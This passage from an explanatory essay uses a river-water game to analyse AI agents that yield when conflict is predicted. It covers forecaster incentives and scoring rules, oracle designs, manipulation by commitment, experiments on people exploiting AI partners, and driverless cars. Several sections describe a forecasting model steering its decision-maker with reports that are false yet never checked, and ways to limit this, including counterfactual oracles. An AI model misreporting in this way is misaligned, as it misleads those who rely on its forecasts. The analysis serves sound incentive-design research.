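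Even with separation, the forecaster may have reason to lie, because when A holds, A never learns what B would have done if A had drawn. Suppose the forecaster gets the quadratic score when A draws and nothing when A holds. If the true chance of resistance is 0.6, an honest report stops A and earns 0. A report of 0.3 lets A draw and earns 0.34 on average, so the forecaster understates the danger. Now suppose that when A holds, A scores the forecast "no conflict if A holds", which is always right and so earns 1. If the true chance is 0.2, an honest report lets A draw and earns only 0.68 on average. The forecaster does better by reporting 0.4, which makes A hold and earns 1, so A never draws.

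A fixed payment of 0.58 for every season in which A holds removes both temptations. An honest forecaster expects to earn this amount when the risk is exactly 0.3. If the true risk is lower, the forecaster expects to earn more than 0.58 by reporting it honestly. If the true risk is higher, the forecaster expects to earn less than 0.58 from any report low enough to make A draw. The forecaster still has no reason to distinguish a risk of 0.6 from one of 0.9, but A can apply its rule without that distinction.

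This solution relies on A having a safe alternative with a known result. Suppose instead that A must draw from one of two intakes, and B resists with probability 0.5 at the upper one and 0.75 at the lower. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, A chooses the upper intake and the forecaster earns 0.5. If the forecaster reports 0.8 for the upper intake and an honest 0.75 for the lower, A chooses the lower and the forecaster earns 0.625. The lie makes conflict more likely, and nobody discovers it because A never uses the upper intake and every forecast that A can check is accurate.

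The example adapts one by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In 2010 they proved that if A always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster reports honestly about the best action. Boeken and colleagues add that, even with separation, the usual scoring rules fail for some ways of turning forecasts into actions, including some that give every action a chance of being chosen.

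One solution, which Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, is for A to choose at random and give more weight to the scores for unlikely choices. If A uses the worse-looking intake in 1% of seasons and multiplies the score by 100 when it does, the forecaster no longer gains by lying about that intake. But A then has to do things that it expects to start a fight, and do them often enough to collect useful data.

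A could also pay the forecaster a share of its own payoff. The forecaster then wants A to take the best action, but many false forecasts would also lead to that action. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending. A must therefore know the difference in value between the actions in advance, so that it can keep the bonus smaller. That difference shrinks towards zero as the risk approaches the threshold, where an accurate forecast matters most. A must also be able to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers a serious obstacle for AI systems.

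### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering A towards a more predictable action raises every forecaster's score equally, so none of them gains from it. Suppose both forecasters tell A that the upper intake has a 0.8 chance of resistance. A goes to the lower intake and each forecaster earns 0. If one of them instead reports the honest 0.5 and A believes it, A goes to the upper intake. The honest forecaster scores 0.5 and the liar scores 0.32, so the honest one earns 0.18 and the liar loses 0.18.

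Hudson's main theorem assumes that, when forecasters disagree, A believes the most favourable forecast for each action. It shows that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium they report honestly about the best action, and A takes it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only such zero-sum payments can achieve this, so this result is unlikely to arise by accident.

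Believing the most favourable forecast is a risky policy for a conflict checker, because one forecaster's careless forecast of 0.1 would be enough to make A draw. With two forecasters, A can use the average instead, under fairly weak assumptions about its preferences. Forecasts about actions A doesn't take may still be somewhat false, but a large lie gives the other forecaster a reason to get that action chosen and profit from the liar's error. If A is willing to choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, forecasters do strictly better by being honest about all of those actions, and A never has to try the dangerous ones.

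Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker mostly chose actions that looked good according to the forecasts, and Hudson deliberately let the forecasting model learn from its influence on those choices. When trained on its own score alone, the model became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

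In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed steering faster and more completely than training the model where it had no influence. Zero-sum training against an exact copy did no better than training without influence. The results held under several changes to the set-up, but Hudson had not tested the method on real data.

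The assumption that forecasters know the same things is a serious limitation. A rival who knows nothing and always reports 0.5 gets a quadratic score of 0.5 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the better-informed forecaster's score doesn't change its reason to steer. If A averages the two forecasts, the false 0.8 for the upper intake still steers A, because the averages are 0.65 for the upper intake and 0.625 for the lower.

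### Paying for accuracy alone

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability from the score, which leaves only a penalty of (p − q)². A doesn't know q, but it can estimate the penalty from repeated cases with the same forecast and action. If B resists in four of ten seasons with a forecast of 0.2, the observed squared gap is 0.04. Part of that gap is due to chance, so A subtracts 0.4 × 0.6 / 9, or about 0.027, which leaves 0.013. A single estimate may be far off, and can be negative, but the estimates are right on average, so honest reporting is the best strategy for a forecaster who cares about average pay. The method needs at least two cases for each action.

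This works even when the forecast affects B directly, as long as an accurate forecast exists. With the map f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the forecaster no longer gains by reporting 0, because that brings an average penalty of 0.01 and the accurate forecast of 0.2 brings none. On the map of war, however, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all bring no penalty, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to announce certain war but still has no reason to choose 0.1, the forecast of the three that makes peace most likely.

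The same penalty, combined with separation, also simplifies learning. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining then gives an accurate forecast, provided that data are unlimited, the model is flexible enough, and every action has some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. This forecast is both stable and optimal under the penalty. A's threshold rule violates the last condition, because a forecast above 0.3 rules out drawing.

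### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, address more directly the risk that a forecaster might manipulate its readers. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains the mechanism. Occasionally, a separate device erases the answer before anyone sees it. If the oracle is scored only on those occasions, its answer cannot affect any outcome used to score it, so an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough to encourage accurate reporting.

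A counterfactual oracle's forecasts can serve as warnings. Suppose the chance of a clash would be 0.6 if nobody heard a forecast, but announcing 0.6 leads B to give way and lowers the chance to 0.1. The oracle reports 0.6, and the warning makes a clash less likely. But 0.6 is not accurate once known, so it would mislead an insurer who wanted to know the risk after the announcement.

For A's checker, the method has a drawback: A has to act without the forecast in the seasons when the device erases it. If A always holds in those seasons, the forecaster's predictions of what happens when A draws are never tested. Suppose instead that the device erases the forecast in one season in twenty, A draws in all of those seasons, and B resists 60% of the time. A then causes a clash about once every 33 seasons to give the forecaster a reason to report accurately. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*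 describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. This avoids the clashes, but the forecasts are then only as accurate as that model is about how B would behave.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can transmit, which gives it less room to manipulate anyone. A checker could likewise output only "draw" or "hold". But that choice determines whether A and B clash, so a forecaster with a reason to steer A could do so with that output alone.

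Neither design helps much if B responds to A's rule and not to the forecast. If B posts guards to make A hold and can't tell which forecasts the device has erased, it posts them every season, including those with erased forecasts. The oracle correctly forecasts resistance, and A holds whenever the forecast isn't erased. Erasing a forecast removes its influence, but B still has the same expectations about A.

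A could announce the erasures in advance and say that it will draw in those seasons whatever happens. In Chicken, B would then accept, because resisting would mean a certain clash. The oracle would learn that B never resists and forecast 0, but it would have learned this only from seasons in which A was certain to draw. In an ordinary season, B may still post guards because it expects A to give way. If A then draws because the forecast is 0, they clash.

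## How others can manipulate an agent that yields to predicted conflict

B can manipulate A even when the forecaster is honest and the forecast is accurate, because B can change what A is forecasting.

Suppose A deals with a different neighbour each season. An ordinary neighbour gets 3 if A holds, 1 if A draws water and the neighbour accepts, and 0 if A draws and the neighbour resists. As in Chicken, it would rather accept than resist if A draws. One neighbour in five has other payoffs, perhaps because its crops would die without the water, and would resist. A can't tell these neighbours from the rest, so it forecasts a 0.2 chance of resistance. That is below its threshold of 0.3, so A draws. The ordinary neighbours accept and get 1.

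Then the neighbours learn A's rule. An ordinary neighbour can sign a contract with guards who will close the channel if A draws, and the contract can set a penalty for calling them off that is too large to be worth paying. If every ordinary neighbour does this, the forecast rises to 1 and A holds. The ordinary neighbours get 3 instead of 1, and the guards never have to close the channel.

A's checker has made no mistake, because the forecast of 1 is correct about what any neighbour would do if A drew water. It stays correct once everybody knows it, and a forecaster paid for accuracy would report it. But 80% of the neighbours are ready to fight only because they gain from it under A's rule. If they had expected A to draw regardless, they would have had no reason to hire guards, and the correct forecast would have been 0.2.

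The change leaves A worse off, although it looks like progress in A's records because clashes fall from one season in five to none. In the earlier Chicken table, A gets 4 by drawing unopposed, −7 from a clash and 0 by holding when B resists, so its average result falls from 1.8 (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 7) to 0.

If A can't see who has hired guards, it has to make the same forecast for every neighbour, so only a few need to hire them. Once more than one in eight of the ordinary neighbours has done so, the forecast passes 0.3 and A holds everywhere. The others then get 3 without hiring guards, so each may wait for somebody else to do it. If A can see the guards and makes a separate forecast for each neighbour, each has to hire its own guards to stop A. A more detailed forecast therefore gives each neighbour more reason to manipulate it.

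### The general argument

The river example is one case of an argument with four premises:

1. A's action depends on how it forecasts that B will react.
2. B can change how it would react, or how it appears to A.
3. B prefers the action that A would take if the forecast changed.
4. The change costs B less than B gains from it.

If all four are true and B knows roughly how A behaves, B does better by making the change. The argument doesn't depend on A's forecasts being wrong, so making them more accurate doesn't refute it.

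Every agent with a conflict checker acts on forecasts of this kind, but so do many agents without one. Under the Chicken payoffs, an A that only pursued its own interests would also give way once resistance was more than 30% likely. The checker makes A more predictable than a human farmer, who might draw out of anger or pride, so that B could never be sure the farmer would give way. A stricter limit also makes manipulation easier. If the threshold were 0.25, commitments by just over one in sixteen of the ordinary neighbours would stop A everywhere.

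A could base its forecasts only on facts that B can't change, such as rainfall. The forecasts would then leave out the guards, and A would meet resistance from every neighbour that had already hired them.

B can either change what it would really do or bluff. Bluffing is safer because, if A draws despite the guards, a bluffing B tells them to stand aside and gets 1, while a committed B gets 0. (States face a similar temptation to exaggerate their resolve before wars.) If A learns to recognise bluffs, B can still commit, and it gains on average as long as A notices and holds more than a third of the time. Better detection therefore stops some of the manipulation, but it may also lead B to replace harmless bluffs with commitments that cause a fight whenever A overlooks them.

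Verbal threats are weaker evidence than guards, but they may be enough to stop A. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, some against a chatbot running GPT-5.2 and others against another person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. If B's threats are equally unreliable, a checker that accounts for this still forecasts a 0.5 chance of resistance, and A still holds back.

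B can also manipulate a checker that ignores words and guards and learns only from past clashes. Suppose A faces the same neighbour every year and forecasts from the last five seasons in which it drew. B resists in two of those seasons, losing 1 each time, and the forecast rises to 0.4. A then stops drawing, so it collects no new data, and B gains 2 every season after that without fighting again.

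B doesn't always want A to hold back more. In Assurance, A already leaves the water alone, so B gains nothing by looking dangerous. In other cases B may want A to go ahead. If a court would award B compensation worth more than the water, B gains by looking peaceful until the checker has approved the action and A has drawn the water, and then suing.

B must also consider how the change affects its dealings with others. Guards are worth hiring if they cost less than 2 a season and A is sure to hold. But B's reputation for fighting also affects its disputes with people who don't give way. Suppose such people make up a share y of B's encounters. If B always fights, it gets 0 with them and 3 with everybody else. If it always accepts, it gets 1 each time. B therefore does better by always fighting if y is below two-thirds. This means one cautious agent among many stubborn ones is in little danger,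 but the danger grows as cautious agents become common. A neighbour that can recognise cautious agents, and threatens only them, avoids the losses from fighting stubborn ones.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an evolutionary model with a similar result. A population that could adapt interacted with agents whose behaviour was preprogrammed, and became less cooperative if it perceived those agents as cooperative enough. The review also warns that exploitation may become the norm if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user.

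### Commitment in Chicken

Game theorists have long known that a player can win at Chicken by giving up the ability to give way. The usual illustration is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. The other driver's best move is then to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees the commitment before deciding and believes it can't be undone. B's contract with its guards works the same way.

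In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel is normally dangerous because the other driver may have done the same. A's rule removes most of that danger, because A has let everybody know that it holds back whenever resistance looks likely, which is in effect a promise to swerve.

Hutter (2021) shows in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* that computer programs can learn such tactics. After each round, an ordinary learning program adjusts its strategy to earn more against the opponent's current strategy. An opponent-aware program also calculates how its adjustment will affect the opponent's next one.

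In one of Hutter's games, a proposer has $10 and offers either $5 to each player or $8 to itself and $2 to a responder. If the responder rejects the unfair split, neither gets anything. An ordinary responder always becomes more willing to accept $2, because $2 is better than nothing. An opponent-aware responder sometimes becomes less willing if it expects the proposer to adjust quickly enough. The proposer earns more from the fair split once the chance of rejection is above three-eighths, so the responder gains by pushing the chance above that figure, which works like A's threshold.

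Hutter then let each program predict how the other would play against it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, these programs reliably learned to cooperate. In Chicken, they could steer an opponent towards the equilibrium that was better for themselves. But when both programs tried this, they could collide, which is the worst outcome for both.

In another game, an aggressive opponent-aware method took advantage of a more restrained one, but two programs using the aggressive method did worse than two using the restrained one. Each owner choosing a program therefore gained by picking the aggressive method, although both would have been better off if neither had. If A answered B's commitments with commitments of its own, both farms could likewise end up worse off than if neither had made any.

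### A theorem about voting

A checker turns information about other people into a decision, much as a voting system does. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost any voting system can be manipulated. Their theorem covers rules that pick one of at least three options from the voters' rankings, involve no randomness, allow any ranking and make it possible for every option to win. Under such a rule, either the same voter's favourite always wins, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. For example, people whose favourite candidate has no chance of winning may do better by voting for their second choice.

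The theorem doesn't prove that A's checker must be open to manipulation, because A has only two actions. With two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win. A could ask all its neighbours whether they want it to draw, then follow the majority, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

A's rule is open to manipulation because it depends on what a neighbour would do, not on what the neighbour wants. Ordinary neighbours and true resisters both want A to hold. When A can tell them apart, it holds only for those who would fight, so ordinary neighbours have a reason to become willing to fight.

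B also differs from a dishonest voter, who misstates their preferences, in that it needn't misrepresent anything. Its contract changes what it will do without changing its preferences, and the forecast describes that behaviour correctly. Checking for lies could therefore expose the voter but wouldn't detect B's manipulation.

The analogy is closer if A can choose among many actions, such as how much water to draw and when, and bases its choice on what several neighbours say they want. Even then, the theorem applies only if the neighbours might rank those actions in any order, but on a river most of them probably want A to take less. The theorem also doesn't cover arrangements in which people pay for the result they want, so it doesn't rule out every remedy.

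### Experiments with cooperative machines

B may feel bad about taking advantage of a considerate neighbour, and that discomfort is one reason not to do it. Some experiments suggest that people feel less bad about taking advantage of machines.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with 1,975 participants in all. Each participant played a game once for money, knowing whether the partner was an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

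In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing. In their Chicken game, both players get 70 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. Stag Hunt resembles Assurance, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. In the Reciprocity game, the last move goes to a player whose partner has just taken a risk out of kindness. The shares of participants who cooperated were these:

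| Decision | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people. In Chicken, 70% expected the AI to give way and 67% expected a person to. Among participants who expected the other player to give way, 57% gave way themselves when that player was an AI and 73% when it was a person. In Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner loses money, the difference was not statistically significant. So participants cooperated less with the AI mainly where they could profit from it. After exploiting a kind partner in the Reciprocity game, they also reported much less guilt if the partner was an AI.

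In Chicken, standing firm against a partner who gives way 69% of the time earns 69 points on average, while giving way earns 54.5. Many participants gave way anyway, forgoing the extra money, and more did so for a person than for a machine. A farm that relies on its neighbours' goodwill might therefore lose some of it by giving an AI system control of its pumps.

The evidence is much stronger for Trust than for Chicken, the game closest to the river example. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, the differences in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level. They also repeated the Trust and Chicken games with 636 more people and different descriptions of the AI. Exploitation persisted in Trust, even when the AI's earnings went to an institution it represented. In Chicken, exploitation was weaker and participants were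 more willing to cooperate in general, possibly because the experiments took place during the Covid pandemic.

Reluctance to exploit machines also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the American participants of 2021. In Trust, 56% of the Japanese second players cooperated with an AI and 66% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the rates were almost identical. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for the Americans. The sample was too small to rule out a modest gap between AI and human partners in Japan, but in Trust the gap was clearly smaller there than in the United States.

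People who play a game only once have no chance to learn how the machine behaves. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) compared single and repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory. In the single games, people were equally likely to cooperate with artificial agents and with other people, unlike the Americans in the 2021 experiments. In the repeated games, they cooperated less with artificial agents. They were also more likely to defect while expecting the agent to cooperate, even though it was acting on behalf of a person. The repeated games are closer to the river example, where neighbours learn over several seasons that A gives way.

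*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial agents of equal ability. People were about 0.65 standard deviations less helpful or generous towards agents. In economic games where each player has to anticipate the other's choices, the difference was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also concludes that AI neither consistently weakens nor strengthens cooperation. A general tendency to exploit machines is therefore less certain than the 2021 results alone suggest.

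People may make worse offers to AI without exploiting any weakness in it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) describes a game in which groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All 2,234 participants were people, but some appeared to their opponents as AI. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less. Players facing one opponent of each kind opened by offering the "AI" about 2.5 points and the "human" about 3.3. However, players who reached a two-person deal kept 5.37 points when their partner was an "AI" and 5.26 when their partner was a "human", a difference that could be chance. The earnings gap didn't clearly change over ten rounds. Participants didn't know how they appeared to others, so the "AI" players had no reason to be more accommodating and no special weakness for their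 opponents to discover.

In other settings, people have treated AI partners at least as well as human ones. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a bot and told them it was either a person or an AI. Each member could contribute up to 100 tokens a round to a shared fund. The label changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all, and it made little difference whether the bot gave everything or nothing. But participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell when one member always gave everything and had no obvious target to exploit.

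Anwar and Georgalos found that when players could talk, people cooperated no less with a chatbot than with each other. One chat before each repeated game raised cooperation with the chatbot, GPT-5.2, from 49% to 84%. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with it than with each other. The chatbot opened by cooperating, rarely defected first, and punished defection for longer than people did, whereas a checker that always gives way to resistance doesn't punish anyone.

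*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared AI agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, although they sometimes broke their promises. The cooperative agents drew less, which suggests that an agent gains little by being as accommodating as possible.

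These experiments measure how people treat machines, but not whether people would change their own dispositions to influence a machine's forecast, as the river neighbours do. A direct test would let participants buy a visible commitment before playing Chicken against a machine. Researchers could then compare how many buy it when the machine yields to predicted resistance and when it doesn't.

### Pedestrians and driverless cars

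In road traffic, a pedestrian can change a driverless car's forecast by stepping into the road. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) treats a car and a pedestrian at a crossing as players in a game of Chicken. Even with the right of way, the pedestrian usually waits for a human driver, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, and it follows the law. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, when Millard-Ball put a driverless car into his model, the pedestrian crossed and the car gave way.

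Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian and being hit is worth −10,000. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian therefore waits for a human driver who fails to stop one time in 1,000, but crosses in front of a driverless car that fails to stop one time in 100,000.

As The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out, the prediction depends on whether people can tell which cars are driverless. With the same numbers, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should wait to step out until about 91% of cars are driverless. If the cars are easy to recognise, the pedestrian can step out in front of the first one on the road.

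Stepping into the road takes almost no effort, and the car can see it. A collision is then nearly certain unless the car brakes, so the car's forecast is correct. Pedestrians can even gain just by acting unpredictably, because a cautious car slows down for anyone who might step out. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's comparison with driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. He also expects driverless cars to exploit one another, for example by cutting in when they can rely on the other car to brake.

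It isn't obvious that anyone should prevent this. Pedestrians often have the right of way already, and Millard-Ball thinks that their new power could make city centres better places to walk. B may likewise have a right to the water, and use guards to get only what it is owed. Knowing how B can make A hold doesn't settle which of them should have the water.

Millard-Ball's result comes from a model, and he hadn't tested it on a real driverless car when the university interviewed him. Cautious cars have caused problems since then, though not necessarily because people exploited them. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had made its cars more assertive. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins relays the newspaper's observations of illegal U-turns, aggressive lane changes and cars rolling through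 crossings. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution had caused disruption. He said that when a delivery truck blocks a lane, for example, the cars now carefully cross the double yellow line to pass it, as human drivers know to do.

Ludwick said the change was meant to avoid disruption, though it could also be read as a response to people taking advantage of timid cars. A car stuck behind a parked truck has much the same trouble as the frozen robot described earlier, and nobody is trying to influence its forecast. Assertive driving may still make manipulation harder, whatever Waymo intended, because people who have seen driverless cars roll through crossings will be less sure that the next one will stop.

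To measure how much pedestrians exploit driverless cars, researchers would need to compare how often people step out in front of recognisable driverless cars and human-driven ones at the same crossings. Counting how often driverless cars brake for pedestrians isn't enough, because some of those people would have stepped out in front of any car. If people are learning to exploit driverless cars, the difference should grow as they become familiar with them.

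## Rules that make manipulation less profitable

B gains from making threats because A always gives way to them. The most direct remedy is for A to sometimes draw water despite a threat.

### Resisting some threats at random

In the example of the ordinary neighbours who hire guards, such a neighbour gets 3 if A holds, 1 if it accepts A's drawing, and 0 if it fights. Suppose A can see who has guards. It always draws when there are none, and draws with probability r when there are some. Hiring guards is then worth 3(1 − r) on average, and doing without them is worth 1. Guards stop paying once r reaches 2/3. (At exactly 2/3 the neighbour is indifferent, so A should go slightly higher.)

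The one neighbour in five that truly would resist still does. A draws against two-thirds of these neighbours, so clashes occur in about 13% of seasons. With A's earlier payoffs of 4 for drawing unopposed, −7 for a clash and 0 for holding in the face of guards, its options compare as follows:

| When A sees guards | Ordinary neighbours | Seasons with a clash | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
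| It always draws | accept | 20% | 1.8 |
| It draws two times in three | accept | 13% | 2.3 |
| It always holds | hire guards | 0% | 0 |

The randomness here keeps ordinary neighbours from hiring guards and spares A some of its fights with the true resisters. The coin toss at the threshold had a different purpose, which was to make a forecast accurate.

The right probability depends on what is at stake for B. In the original Chicken table, where B loses 7 in a clash, A has to draw only 4 times in 11. If the spare water is worth 5 to ordinary neighbours instead of 3, A has to draw 4 times in 5. If A doesn't know this and keeps drawing with probability 2/3, guards are worth 5/3 on average, so every neighbour hires them. Clashes then occur in two-thirds of seasons, more than three times as often as if A had always drawn.

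If B is bluffing, it still gets 1 when A draws, so a bluff with no penalty benefits B at any probability below 1. Random resistance therefore deters only commitments that B can't take back.

A also has to carry out its policy. Once it faces guards who will certainly fight, drawing is worth −7 and holding is worth 0, so A always has a reason to make an exception. As with the coin toss, drawing also breaks A's safety limit. Baumann also points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a policy of refusing threats makes threateners worse off, which may give them a reason to punish agents that adopt it.

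### Driverless cars that sometimes don't stop

An agent needs to risk a clash less often when the clash would hurt the other side more. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review a model built on this principle. A car and a pedestrian approach the same spot at right angles, and on each turn both choose to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but a collision is much worse. Solving the game backwards from the last squares gives the best strategy at every distance. Each side sometimes refuses to slow down, and becomes more likely to yield as the collision point gets closer.

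A car that follows the model occasionally keeps going and, even more rarely, hits somebody. That small risk makes some pedestrians wait.

How small it can be depends on how people weigh a collision against a delay, which is hard to measure. When Camara and Fox's group had pairs of volunteers walk towards each other in a laboratory, the volunteers behaved as if bumping into each other was no worse than losing about three seconds. In virtual reality, volunteers facing a simulated car would accept almost any delay to avoid being hit. A car that used the laboratory figure would drive far too aggressively.

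Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical, and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They propose milder penalties imposed more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close. In the earlier example with invented numbers, crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision valued at −10,000 cancels that gain, and so does a 1 in 5 chance of a penalty valued at −5.

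They use braking distances to work out how close the car can get. At 10 metres per second, with invented but plausible values for reaction times and grip, a car needs about 17 metres to stop. A pedestrian needs the car to be about 28 metres away to be sure of getting clear of a car two metres wide. Between 17 and 28 metres, only the car can reliably prevent a collision. A car that enters this zone may frighten a pedestrian without making a collision unavoidable. But pedestrians who learn that the car always stops in time may stop being afraid, and the threat would then no longer work.

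The model assumes that all pedestrians have the same preferences, so somebody who crosses slowly because of a bad hip would get the same jet of water as a teenager who steps out for fun. Camara and Fox also note that the legality of inflicting even small penalties on the public is unclear.

### Making a hostile stance expensive

On the river, pretending doesn't pay if a hostile stance costs an ordinary neighbour more than the 2 it gains when A holds.

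The rule has to penalise the stance rather than the fight. A heavy fine for closing A's channel would change nothing, because A holds when it sees the guards, and the guards never have to close the channel.

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about the person who takes it because others would find it too expensive. Suppose the river authority charges 2.5 to register an objection, and A holds only for neighbours who have paid. An ordinary neighbour would end up with 0.5 if it paid, so it doesn't object. A neighbour does pay if it would otherwise lose a crop worth 10. A draws in four seasons out of five, nobody fights, and A's average result is 3.2, which is higher than in any row of the table above.

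However, a price favours people who are both willing and able to pay it. A poor farmer may not have 2.5 to save a crop worth 10, while a rich rival may pay it just to keep A's fields dry. Who receives the money also matters. If A does, it gains by announcing that it will draw water it doesn't want. If the money goes on guards' wages, it pays for guards who are idle all season.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism sets the price separately for each case and ensures that no party can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Each party reports which of two actions it prefers and how much more that action is worth to it. A coordinator picks the action with the higher total, and each party pays the amount the others lose because of its presence. Suppose drawing is worth 3 more to A than holding, while holding is worth 2 more to A's neighbour. If the neighbour reports 2, A draws. If it falsely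 reports 10, A holds, but the neighbour has to pay the 3 that A loses, for something worth only 2. A neighbour whose crops are dying, and to whom holding really is worth 10 more, also pays 3 and gains 7 overall.

When A draws, it pays the 2 that its neighbour loses. The neighbour can't receive this money, or it would report 2.9 to collect more. An outsider has to take it, so the neighbour gets no compensation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) mentions a line of research, begun in 2006, on returning some of this money without spoiling the incentives.

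Neighbours can also defeat the mechanism by colluding. Suppose drawing is worth 5 to A and holding is worth 2 to each of two neighbours. A should draw, because 5 is more than the neighbours' combined 4. But if both neighbours report 6, A holds, and neither neighbour pays anything, because the other's report would have stopped A by itself. The mechanism also assumes that the coordinator can enforce its decision, but a neighbour that loses can still send its guards.

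### Entitlements and the heckler's veto

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about hostile crowds. If the police may silence a speaker whenever the audience threatens violence, opponents can silence anyone by threatening it. Lawyers call this a heckler's veto, a phrase coined by the legal scholar Harry Kalven. According to Patrick Schmidt's entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the courts' main concern is the incentive to threaten violence. The resulting principle is that the authorities should control the crowd and let the speaker continue.

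In *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949), the Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn the conviction of a man whose speech had set off a riot outside the hall. It ruled for civil rights demonstrators in *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963), which Freedom Forum's *Heckler's Veto* presents as a rejection of the heckler's veto. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court struck down a county's scheme for charging groups for permits according to how much policing it expected their marches to need. Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal advocacy group, explains that the scheme made unpopular groups pay more. A river authority that billed A for security in proportion to its neighbours' hostility would have the same fault, because the neighbours could price A out of the river by hiring guards.

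The doctrine has exceptions. Some speech, such as obscenity and "fighting words", has no protection. In *Feiner v. New York* (1951), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who kept talking to an increasingly hostile crowd after the police had asked him three times to stop. Justice Hugo Black objected that the police should first have done everything reasonable to protect him. Justia's *Speech Plus* says that the Court's position on stopping a speech because of the crowd "remains unclear". Schmidt observes that the practical case for removing the speaker gets stronger as the crowd grows, so a large enough threat may still work.

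An agent that followed this approach would decide whether to draw water by its entitlement, not by whether it expects B to resist. If A has a permit for 50 litres a second, it draws that amount whether or not B has hired guards. If A has no permit, it draws nothing, even if B wouldn't object. As a result, nobody gains by hiring guards to influence A.

But the courts can rely on the police to hold back a crowd, and A has no police. Unless the river authority keeps the channel open, A is back to always drawing, with clashes in 20% of seasons. The doctrine also restrains only governments, so speakers are free to cancel a speech if they fear a riot. Applied to the river, it would bar the authority from stopping A because of B's guards, but it wouldn't require A to draw.

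Permits can also be unfair or out of date. The farmer whose crops will die may have arrived after the authority had allocated all the water. A checker that looks only at permits would ignore this farmer's resistance, although it may be A's best evidence that the permits need changing.

### Which reactions to ignore

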